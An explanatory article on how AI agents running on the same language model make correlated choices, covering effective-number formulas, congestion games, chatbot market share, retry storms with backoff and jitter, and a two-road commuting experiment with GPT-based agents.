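# How AI agents behave when many of them run on the same model

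## What it means for many agents to share one model

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying a product, booking a room or moving money. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including commands that operate other software. Only a few companies train the strongest models, and everyone else pays to use them. As a result, many agents working for people who have never met run on the same few models, and they can make similar choices without anyone coordinating them.

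Researchers call the use of one model by many agents algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can lower the welfare of a whole group even when it is the more accurate choice for each member. Similarity helps, however, when the agents' users need to make the same choice. How much it matters depends on how similar the agents are and on what they are trying to do.

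### What the model supplies and what can still differ

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. The program varies from one product to the next, but the model is often the same. Agents share a model when they use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. For example, two booking services with different names and screens can send every decision to one shared model.

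The shared model mostly determines the choices that users leave open. If a user asks for a hotel near the station for under $150, and six hotels fit but the user has no preference among them, the choice depends on the model's tendencies. It might favor certain kinds of description, settle for the first listing with good reviews, or react in a standard way to a notice that only two rooms remain. Together, these tendencies make up a policy, the rule that maps what an agent sees to the probabilities of its actions. Nobody has to write this rule down, because it is encoded in the model's weights, and every agent running on the model has the same one.

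Two agents on one model can still act differently. A language model picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can lead to two different bookings. Agents also receive different instructions from users, build up different memories, work with different tools and see different personal data. Personal data separates agents only when it is relevant to the choice. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that try to book the same lodging for the same date because their users' wishes overlap enough, although one user wants the beach and a fitness center and the other wants good public transport.

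Copies of a model that draw their answers at random can still agree often, because they draw from the same probabilities. If a model gives one of two hotels a 90% chance, two copies agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people open questions, such as to name a letter of the alphabet or a city, and recorded how often two independent answers matched. When neither matching nor differing was rewarded, all 16 models agreed with copies of themselves substantially more often than people agreed with one another. Agreement fell when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the drawing more random, and when they gave the copies personas based on the human participants. But in the versions of the test that rewarded matching or differing, copies still agreed more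 than people did, even at extreme temperatures.

### Shared policies, herding and common triggers

Suppose 1,000 agents all book the same hotel on a Monday morning. One explanation is that they share a policy. On this explanation, the agents know nothing of one another, but each reads the same listings and applies the same rule, so each picks the same hotel. They would have made the same choice if each had booked on a different morning.

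The agents may instead have booked the same hotel because they were herding, that is, copying what they saw others do. An agent sees that the hotel has taken 200 bookings in the past hour and treats that as a sign of quality. Agents can herd even when they run on entirely different models, and the bookings that started it may have been accidental.

Agents could also act alike because they respond to a common trigger. If the hotel cuts its price at nine o'clock, every agent watching the price acts at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, built a version of this into a simulated stock market by giving every trading agent the same eight pieces of commentary in each round.

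These causes can be distinguished by what makes the similarity go away. Hiding the booking counts stops herding but doesn't affect a shared policy. If news of the price cut reaches agents at different times, they book at different times, though they may all still end up at the same hotel by evening. Moving half the agents to a different model weakens a shared policy, provided the second model behaves differently. Real episodes usually combine these causes. For example, a price cut may determine when agents act, while a shared policy makes their responses identical. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI financial advisers and treats shared data, shared models and synchronized automation as separate channels, which makes it possible to see when a remedy for one doesn't affect another.

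The agents may also have chosen the same hotel because it was cheaper, closer and better kept than the others, so any sensible agent or person would have picked it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that agreement counts as monoculture only against a baseline, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. For example, two models that each get 95% of easy questions right will agree on about 90% of them even if they share no quirks, so anyone using a baseline that ignores question difficulty will mistake their competence for monoculture. Jo shows that conclusions also depend on which models and questions are compared.

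The naming questions of Ballestero and colleagues avoid this problem, because no letter of the alphabet is the best one. For the hotel, a tester could shuffle the listings or reword the descriptions without changing any facts. If the agents then all switch to another hotel, they didn't choose the first one on merit. Even when agents do choose on merit, their agreement can cause problems, because a hotel with 80 rooms may be the best choice for any one guest but can't hold 1,000.

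### The effective number of independent agents

Choices by different agents are correlated when they match more often than they would by chance.

Let N agents each choose between two hotels, the Harbour and the Park, and record a 1 for the Harbour and a 0 for the Park. The average of these numbers is the share of agents at the Harbour. Each agent's choice has variance s², and any two agents' choices have correlation r. The variance of the average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of agents, and divides by N²:

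Variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s² [(1 − r)/N + r]

Only the first term in the last bracket shrinks as the population grows. With r = 0, a large population is very steady because individual deviations cancel out. With any positive r, a variance of s²r remains however many agents join. Ross and colleagues derive the same split, call this remainder a floor, and measure one among trading agents.

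Fully independent agents, n of them, would have an average with variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

The idea comes from survey statistics. Kohli, who extends the formula to agents spread over several providers, traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on the design effect. For example, interviews with ten neighbors give less information than interviews with ten strangers from ten towns, because neighbors resemble one another.

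For N = 1,000 and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7 and the effective number is about 3.3, so 1,000 agents vary about as much as three or four independent ones. Adding agents hardly helps. The effective number is 2.7 for ten agents, 3.26 for 100 and 3.33 for a million, which is the ceiling, 1/r. Even at r = 0.01, a correlation few people would notice by watching any two agents, 1,000 agents have an effective number of only 91.

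Agents that draw their actions separately can still be correlated, because the policy's probabilities shift with circumstances, and they shift for every agent at once. Suppose small changes in the two listings, such as a new photograph or a reworded first line, tilt the model toward the Harbour on half of all nights and toward the Park on the other half. Each agent books the Harbour with probability 77% on the first kind of night and 23% on the second. Over many nights each hotel gets half the bookings, and r is about 0.3. On any given night, though, a thousand agents split around 770 to 230. If they were independent and had even odds, the number booking each hotel would typically differ from 500 by only 16.

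The formula measures variation around the average, but not the average itself. A policy that gave the Harbour 90% every night would produce a correlation of zero across nights, even though the Harbour would always be full.

### Why the same correlation hurts in one game and helps in another

In economics, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. For example, two agents might each have to book one of two cafés without communicating. In the first table, each agent's user wants a quiet place to work, and a café is quiet only if it has one customer. This is a congestion game, in which an option gets worse as more participants choose it. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

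| Quiet place to work | Second agent books North | Second agent books South |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent books North** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **First agent books South** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now suppose the two users want to meet each other. The cafés and the agents haven't changed, but this is a coordination game, in which participants do better when their choices match.

| Meeting each other | Second agent books North | Second agent books South |
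|---|---|---|
| **First agent books North** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent books South** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each agent books each of the two cafés half the time, and their choices have correlation r, the chance that they book the same one is (1 + r)/2. Independent agents succeed half the time, whether their users want to meet or to work quietly apart. At r = 0.3 the agents book the same café 65% of the time, so users who want to meet succeed 65% of the time and users who want quiet succeed 35%. At r = 1 the agents always book the same café, so users who want to meet always succeed and users who want quiet never do.

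With larger numbers, this becomes crowding, where too many agents choose the same limited resource while alternatives stay underused. If the Harbour and the Park have 550 rooms each, independent agents would almost never fill either one. With r = 0.3, 770 agents try for one hotel on a typical night. That hotel turns 220 of them away while 320 rooms stay empty at the other, even though the two hotels together have enough rooms for everyone. The two-road experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) is a congestion game of the same general kind.

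With more than two options, differing should be easier than matching, even for independent players. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who picks uniformly at random among n options guarantees a success rate of 1/n when the goal is to match and (n − 1)/n when the goal is to differ, and that no strategy guarantees more. With five options, those rates are 20% and 80%.

When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching answers, copies of one language model agreed 72% of the time and people agreed 31% of the time. When they rewarded different answers, people agreed only 3.5% of the time, but copies of one model still agreed 27% of the time. The models did respond to the incentive, and their written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer was needed. But copies that reason in the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. Stating in the instructions that the other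 player was an identical copy changed the reasoning but had little effect on the results.

According to the theory in the same paper, breaking the symmetry between agents requires that they either differ enough from each other or can randomize reliably. Asking a model to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random improved its performance when agents were rewarded for choosing differently. Raising the temperature also helped in those games, but it worsened results when agents were rewarded for matching. The right amount of randomness to build into an agent therefore depends on the game, and the same agent may need to choose differently from others when booking hotels but match them when arranging a meeting.

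### How concentrated use is now

The most quoted figure for chatbot market share comes from Statcounter, a web analytics company. According to the search-marketing firm SeoProfy, Statcounter's data gave ChatGPT 80.48% of the market and Google's Gemini 10.91% in September 2026. *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), Statcounter's own release on the April data, explains that the data counts referrals, the visits that chatbots send to websites. A chatbot that rarely links to other sites would score low however many people used it, and Statcounter leaves out Grok entirely because Grok does not pass on referral data. ChatGPT's share of referrals fell from 84.21% in April 2025 to 76.85% in April 2026, so September's figure was a partial recovery.

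Other ways of counting give very different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) combines website and app activity. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates of web visits alone, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports a user count from the data firm Sensor Tower.

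All of these describe people talking to chatbots. Spending is a better guide to the agents that businesses build and run. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates what companies pay for direct access to models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first in the estimate. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) counts how many American businesses using Ramp, a payments company, pay each provider.

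| What the figure counts | When (2026) | Largest | Second | Third | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits sent to websites | September | ChatGPT 80.5% | Gemini 10.9% | | SeoProfy, from Statcounter |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September | ChatGPT over 81% | | | EconoTimes |
| Web visits, seven chatbots | October | ChatGPT 56.6% | Gemini 24.7% | Claude 11.7% | Momentic |
| Users of AI assistants | End of May | ChatGPT 46.4% | Gemini 27.7% | Claude 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
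| Business spending on model access | To September | Anthropic 55% | OpenAI 31% | Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| US businesses that pay the provider | October | Anthropic 44.8% | OpenAI 40.6% | SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |

Business use is spread more evenly across providers than chatbot use as measured by Statcounter, but it is becoming more concentrated. Menlo estimates that the two largest providers took 86% of spending on model access, up from 67% a year earlier. One way to compare the markets is by the probability that two random draws come from the same provider, which is the sum of the squared shares. Kohli puts this at 0.66 for Statcounter's September data, and Menlo's shares give about 0.41. Spending is an imperfect proxy for the number of decisions, since open-source models accounted for only 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

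Each large provider also sells several models, and many businesses buy from more than one provider. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses pay for AI at all, so at least 28.6% must pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, four model lines from those two companies (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of the spending Kharazian tracked in October. Agents on different models are also not independent. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models instead of copies of one, agreement fell, but the models were still better than people at matching each other and worse at staying apart.

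## Retry storms in computer networks and scheduled AI agents

Identical programs were overloading shared services long before language models existed, so network engineers have decades of experience with how this happens and what stops it. Each program, called a client, sends a request to a server at a set time and sends it again if no answer comes. This is harmless when one client does it, but thousands doing it at the same moment can keep a service down for hours.

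Engineers call it a thundering herd when many clients wake and send requests at once. Often only a clock or a restart links the clients. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, mention users who fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. They also describe Sprite, an operating system whose clients checked a file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back from a failure, a number of clients went through their recovery steps in unison, which considerably delayed recovery.

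### Routers that fall into step

Machines can also synchronize without any outside signal. Routers, which pass data between networks, regularly send each other messages about the available routes. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, each router on one network sent these messages every 120 seconds, on its own timer. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending at the same time.

Floyd and Jacobson traced this kind of behavior to when routers restarted their timers. A router did so only after it had finished preparing its own message and processing any others that arrived in the meantime. If each message takes 0.11 seconds to handle, and router B's timer runs out while router A is still preparing its message, each router has two messages to handle. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began and restart their timers at the same moment, so they are now in step. Larger groups also run slower,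 because ten routers in step spend 1.1 seconds on messages in each round, while a router on its own spends 0.11. The group therefore drifts later and later until its timing overlaps with another router's, and that router joins the group.

In one simulation, 20 routers with two-minute timers started at scattered times and were all synchronized after about a day. In a second run with different random numbers, groups of up to five routers formed but kept breaking up. The change from unsynchronized to synchronized is abrupt, and adding a single router can be enough to synchronize a whole network.

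Small random variations in the timers did not prevent this. For routers that took 0.3 seconds to process a message, Floyd and Jacobson calculated that each timer needed at least a second of added randomness. Their simple, safe fix was to draw every interval at random from between half and one and a half times the normal one. The routers had all followed the same rule from the start, and this caused no trouble while they followed it at different times.

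### Retries that multiply

A thundering herd becomes a retry storm when the requests fail and the clients send them again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients resend those a second later, along with 10,100 new requests. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and retries make up a growing share of the traffic.

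Retries also multiply when a request passes through several layers of software. Suppose a web page calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database is failing, one click by a user can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to it. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article from Amazon Web Services, gives a figure of 243 for five layers with three tries each, and advises engineers to retry at only one layer.

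AI agents add another layer of retries, because an agent that sees a tool fail will often try again even though the software beneath it has already done so several times. If an agent made four attempts on top of Google's three layers, the database could receive 256 requests. The engineering blog TianPan.co (2026) describes a version of this problem with a single agent, which reaches its usage limit, retries, and uses up the rest of the user's allowance on requests that also hit the limit. The blog recommends at most two or three retries per operation, counted across all layers.

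### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases where a temporary shock overloads a system and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulation of a retry storm. A server could answer 35 requests per time step, and 30 new ones arrived each step. Clients resent a request every four steps until it was answered. The server recovered from a mild surge in demand, but after a more severe one, its backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. Once requests waited longer than four steps, clients sent each of them at least twice, so 30 requests became at least 60 and the server fell further behind. It also wasted effort on repeats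 of requests it had already answered.

If overloaded servers crash, demand may have to fall far below its normal level before they can recover. Google gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 won't stop the crashes, because the full load reaches the restarted servers before enough of them are running to handle it. If only 10% are healthy at any moment, the load has to drop to about 1,000.

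In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted three days. In most cases engineers ended the failure by turning traffic away. Companies often accept the risk because running systems this way is efficient. For example, if a database can handle 300 requests per second and a cache answers 90% of requests for it, the operator can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle.

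AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes an outage in which the recovery took much longer than the repair. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, 2025, a software bug erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but by then the system that manages the physical machines behind EC2, AWS's computer-rental service, had lost its leases on many of them. A lease is a short-term registration that a machine needs before it can accept new work.

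The system then tried to renew the leases across its whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, went back into the queue and timed out again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse." AWS engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM all the leases were back. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after the repair. The repeated attempts came from AWS's own systems, and the company does not report a retry storm by customers.

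### Backoff, jitter and retry budgets

The standard remedy has two parts. With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure. With jitter, it also adds a random element to the wait, so that clients that failed together don't return together. Brooker (2015), in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, recommended a version called full jitter:

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))

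Here, attempt is 0 before the first retry, 1 before the second, and so on. The base is the upper limit on the first wait. The limit doubles after every failure until it reaches the cap. With a base of 10 seconds and a cap of 60, the limits for the first five retries are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 60 seconds. Before each retry, the client waits a random time between zero and the current limit.

Suppose 1,000 clients each send a request at nine o'clock. The service accepts 100 requests and rejects 900, and from then on it can accept up to 100 per second. Without jitter, every rejected client waits the full limit, so all 900 return together ten seconds later. The service accepts another 100, and the remaining 800 return together 20 seconds after that. Serving everyone takes ten waves in all, and the service is idle between them.

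With full jitter, the 900 clients spread their first retries over ten seconds, at about 90 per second. By chance, a few of those seconds get more than 100 requests, so about six clients fail again. Those clients succeed within the next 20 seconds.

| | Backoff only | Backoff with full jitter | First request also spread over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total requests sent** | 5,500 | About 1,900 | 1,000 |
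| **Requests in the busiest second** | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 26 |
| **Time until the last client succeeds** | 430 seconds | Under 30 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |

Backoff alone does badly here because it spaces out the waves of retries without making them smaller. Clients that retried every second would all have succeeded after nine seconds, provided rejecting a request used none of the server's capacity. According to TianPan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026), backoff without jitter performed so poorly in AWS's simulations that it had to be removed from the comparison charts. The post also recommends adding jitter to the first request, as in the table's last column.

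Jitter doesn't reduce the number of requests clients need to make, so engineers often limit retries as well. Google suggests a retry budget, for example 60 retries per minute for each running program, beyond which failed requests aren't retried. AWS builds a similar limit into its client software. Each retry uses a token, and a client without tokens can retry only at a slow, fixed rate.

A circuit breaker is more drastic, since it stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS warns that circuit breakers are difficult to test and can lengthen recovery considerably. Identical breakers can also cause a new surge of traffic, because if they trip together and pause for the same time, they will all let traffic through again at the same moment.

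In a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, exponential backoff removed the failure. Having the server answer original requests before retries also removed it, without the extra waiting that backoff causes.

### Agents that start work on the hour

Scheduled AI agents can form a thundering herd because people like round times and products offer them as defaults. In Anthropic's service for running scheduled tasks in the cloud, a daily task starts at 9:00 AM local time unless the user changes it. Time zones stagger these starts, but within each zone, all the tasks that keep the default are scheduled for the same minute. Switching some of these agents to another model would reduce the load on the first model's servers, but any website that all the agents visit at nine would be just as busy.

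According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, shifts the start of each scheduled task so that many sessions don't call the company's servers at the same moment. Tasks in Anthropic's desktop application start a few minutes late for the same reason. In Claude Code, recurring tasks can be delayed by up to 30 minutes, or by up to half the interval if they run more often than hourly, according to third-party notes at jc-aiwiki. An earlier version allowed at most 15 minutes. An hourly task set for 9:00 may therefore run at 9:30, which is fine for a news summary but could be too late for an auction.

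These offsets are fixed, so a given task is always late by the same amount, but they differ between tasks and so still spread the load. Claude Code calculates the offset from the task's identification number, according to jc-aiwiki. AWS similarly gives each machine a constant delay for its own scheduled jobs. Any overload then recurs in a regular pattern, so engineers can trace the cause more easily than if it occurred at random.

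### Why the delay should not come from the model

A developer could also instruct the model to choose a random number of seconds to wait before trying again, but language models are poor at choosing randomly. In *How Random is Random?* (2024), Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several models to produce sequences of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly all the biases that people show in this task, often more strongly, although the older GPT-3.5 came closer to chance.

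How often copies of a model give the same answer matters most for a group of agents. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies still matched 27% of the time when they were rewarded for differing. A match rate can't exceed the probability of the most common answer, so the model must give some answer at least 27% of the time. If 1,000 agents chose their delays this way, about 270 or more would act in the same second, compared with about 17 if each delay were drawn uniformly at random from 60 seconds. The researchers tested choices such as letters and cities, so the rate for delays could be higher or lower.

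A model's random draws as it writes do not solve this, because every copy draws from the same probabilities. If 37 seconds is the most probable delay for one copy, it is the most probable for the others too. At a temperature of zero, where a model always takes its most probable option, copies with the same instructions and information would all wait the same amount of time. A higher temperature would vary the delays more, but it would also make the rest of the agent's work more erratic.

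The delay should therefore come from outside the model. The program that runs the agent can get a number from the operating system's random number generator, or calculate an offset from an identification number, as Claude Code does. An agent that can run code could also call the generator directly.

### When the agents want the same appointment

Suppose a clinic releases 40 appointments at nine o'clock, and 1,000 agents each try to book one for a different patient. If every agent first waits a random time of up to a minute, a delay known as jitter, the clinic's website stays up. The delay changes which 40 patients get appointments, but the other 960 still get nothing.

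The delay also gives each agent a reason to cheat by skipping it. With about 17 requests arriving per second, the appointments are gone in roughly 2.4 seconds. An agent that waits has a 4% chance of getting one, while an agent that skips the delay is almost certain to. Skipping is therefore the best response (the action that does best given what the others do), but if every agent skips, the requests all arrive at once again. The clinic could prevent this by collecting requests for ten minutes and then drawing the winners at random, so that speed gives no advantage.

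Jitter is more useful when there are enough appointments for everyone. Suppose 100 agents are booking from 100 free appointments, and all of them prefer Tuesday at ten, then Tuesday at eleven, and so on down the same list. If they all act at once, one gets the first appointment and 99 fail, then one gets the second and 98 fail, and so on, for a total of 5,050 requests. If jitter spreads them out so that they arrive one at a time, each books the first appointment still free, and they send only 100 requests. Agents that must act at once can pick at random among the free appointments instead. About 63% of the agents still without an appointment then succeed in each round, for a total of around 160 requests.

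Staggering the agents works here because booked appointments disappear from the list, so later agents choose something else. Agents choosing routes can still crowd the same road round after round, because a road stays on the map as it fills. Similarly, AI financial advisers that spread their sales over several days may still all sell the same shares.

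## Route-choosing agents that crowd the same road

A driver choosing between two roads wants the one other drivers avoid, so choosing well requires a forecast of what they will do. But if all the drivers receive the same forecast and react to it in the same way, they make it wrong. For decades before language models could choose a route, economists studied this problem using the example of a bar.

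### The El Farol bar and the minority game

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, and they enjoy the evening only if no more than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another, so each has to predict attendance from earlier weeks. If they all predict 40, all 100 go, and if they all predict 80, nobody goes. Any forecast that they all share and act on will be wrong, however good the data behind it.

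In Arthur's model, people use different forecasting rules. One might predict the same attendance as last week, and another the opposite. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) reports that average attendance then stays near the threshold, although attendance fluctuates a lot from week to week. More of the rules lead people to go when the bar has been quiet than when it has been full.

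The minority game, which Challet and Zhang introduced in 1997, is a simpler version of the route-choice problem. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two options, and those in the smaller group win. If 101 players choose at random, the number picking each option typically differs from half by about five, and this deviation grows with the square root of the number of players. *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (Vemula and Biswas, 2025) explains that players who remember recent rounds and use varied strategies can come closer to an even split.

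Identical players can also spread out if their shared policy includes the right amount of randomness, so that only some of them move. In one rule that Vemula and Biswas test, each player in the larger group switches with a probability equal to the difference between the groups divided by twice the size of the larger one. With groups of 60 and 41, the probability is 19/120, or about 16%. On average, nine or ten players move, and the groups end up almost equal.

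### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari of the University of Tokyo had 50 agents each commute every day on one of two identical roads. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. That is about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 with half the commuters on it, and 100 with all of them.

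Let p be the share of commuters on the first road. They each spend 20 + 80p minutes, and the remaining share, 1 − p, spend 20 + 80(1 − p). The average is

Average time = p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)[20 + 80(1 − p)] = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²]

Since p² + (1 − p)² equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², this simplifies to

Average time = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

An even split gives the lowest possible average, 60 minutes. If all 50 commuters tossed coins to choose a route, the average would be 60.8 minutes, because chance makes the split slightly uneven.

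Every agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode turned off. Each day, the model received a separate request for each agent with the rules, the agent's own roads and travel times over the past five days, and, in three of the four conditions, a traffic broadcast. The request also included an instruction to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information. Agents could not communicate or see one another's choices. They started on random roads on the first day and chose their own on the next 59 days. Each condition ran ten times.

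| Daily broadcast | Average trip | Agents taking the previous day's emptier road | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| The previous day's travel times | 71 minutes | 69% | 66% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 minutes | 54% | 71% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | 4% | 7% |

Without a broadcast, the agents still remembered their own trips, and the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. In one run, the agents split 29 to 21 on the second day. The next day, every agent on the slower road moved to the faster one and only two went the other way, so 48 of the 50 ended up in traffic on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents switched roads and hit traffic every day.

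The plain tip worked well because the agents followed it only about half the time. Adding a one-sentence warning made the average trip about 30 minutes longer.

### Why the agents stayed on the slow road

With the warning, about 96% of the agents kept using the same road. At a split of 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of its drivers switched alone, that driver would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only their own choice, so this split is not one. An even split is, because a driver who switched would become the 26th on the other road and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60.

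Self-interested agents should therefore have left the crowded road, but all ten groups were still stuck on it when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

The warning that drivers would switch to the emptier road discouraged agents from taking it, apparently because they expected others to do so. The road therefore stayed empty, and the next day's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although these may not reflect how the model reached its choices. The agents didn't correct the error with experience. In groups of 20, warned agents switched after only 3% of slow trips, and the few that had a fast trip almost always returned to the slow road the next day.

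The agents avoided the road they expected others to take instead of copying anyone, so they weren't herding. They shared a policy, and the broadcast triggered it in all of them. When the researchers replaced the warning and tip with plain travel times on day 31, 96% to 100% of the agents took the road that had been nearly empty, and the traffic jam moved there. Over days 36 to 50, the average trip fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the researchers instead replaced plain travel times with the warning and tip, no agent took the emptier road on the first day of the warning.

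The time lost above 60 minutes has two parts. Let f be the share of agents that take the previous day's emptier road. The share on any given road is either f or 1 − f, so it is equally far from one half in both cases. Averaging over many days gives

Average time = 60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term is bias, meaning agents take the emptier road too often or too rarely on average. The second is variation from day to day. Bias accounted for about 34 minutes both without a broadcast and with the warning, and variation added almost nothing in either case. With travel times, bias accounted for 6 minutes and variation for 5. With the tip, bias accounted for 0.4 minutes and variation for 4.

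The effective number of independent agents measures only variation, so it leaves out the most serious problem here, which is how bad the agents' choices were on average. The published figures imply an effective number of about 7 for the 50 agents that saw travel times and about 32 for those that got the warning. The warned agents' choices varied fairly independently, but the average choice was very bad, and their trips were 24 minutes longer.

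### Warning only some of the agents

Agents that see travel times take the emptier road about 70% of the time, which is too often, while warned agents take it only 4% of the time. Mixing the two groups can therefore bring the split close to even. If a share x of the agents gets the warning and the rest get travel times, the expected share on the emptier road is 0.70(1 − x) + 0.04x, which equals one half when x is about 0.30.

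In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In groups of 50, the shortest average trip was 63.5 minutes, with 12 warned agents. Giving every agent the plain tip worked nearly as well, at 64 minutes, so the warning helped only by correcting the overreaction to travel times.

Giving every agent more information worked less well. When the broadcast added travel times to the warning, so that agents could see how fast the other road had been, the average fell only from 95 minutes to 86. Adding travel times to the plain tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip.

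Mixing different models might also balance the traffic, but the researchers didn't test mixed groups. Their results for separate models suggest that mixing wouldn't be enough here. Under the warning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, small models from Anthropic and Google, each took the emptier road only 13% of the time. If each model kept its own average, an equal mix of these two and GPT-5.4 mini would put about 10% of drivers on that road, and bias alone would bring the average trip to about 86 minutes.

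### Other models and reasoning settings

The researchers ran the tip and the warning five times each for several models and settings. They called a run frozen if the split was at least 75 to 25 on average, no more than 20% of agents changed roads each day, and the same road had the majority for at least ten days in a row.

| Model and setting | Average trip with the tip | With tip and warning | Frozen runs with the warning |
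|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 minutes | 94 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 minutes | 70 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 minutes | 75 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 minutes | 78 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 minutes | 90 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 minutes | 88 minutes | 0 of 5 |
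| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 minutes | 83 minutes | 0 of 5 |

The warning added little for Claude and Gemini partly because they already avoided the emptier road when they got only the tip. With the warning, the time lost to their bias grew by 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their choices also became steadier, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. Three of Claude's runs narrowly missed the definition of frozen, with just under 21% of agents changing roads each day.

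Reasoning made the warning much less harmful for GPT-5.4 mini but had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. With reasoning on, the plain tip was enough to freeze all five Luna runs. In the run the researchers checked, 88% of Luna's stated reasons under the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. Luna seems to have anticipated the other drivers' reactions without any warning, and if every copy of a model does this, they can all choose the same wrong road.

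The instructions may have encouraged this, because every request asked the agent to consider how others would react. An agent told only to keep its user's trip short might anticipate others' reactions less and follow the tip more. In the experiment, stronger warnings and longer personal histories still produced frozen groups, but one paraphrase of the warning brought the average down to 83 minutes.

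### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, for a fixed payment plus a bonus for shorter trips. Half the groups saw travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. Trips averaged 62 minutes in both conditions, the same as expected if 20 commuters chose their routes by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

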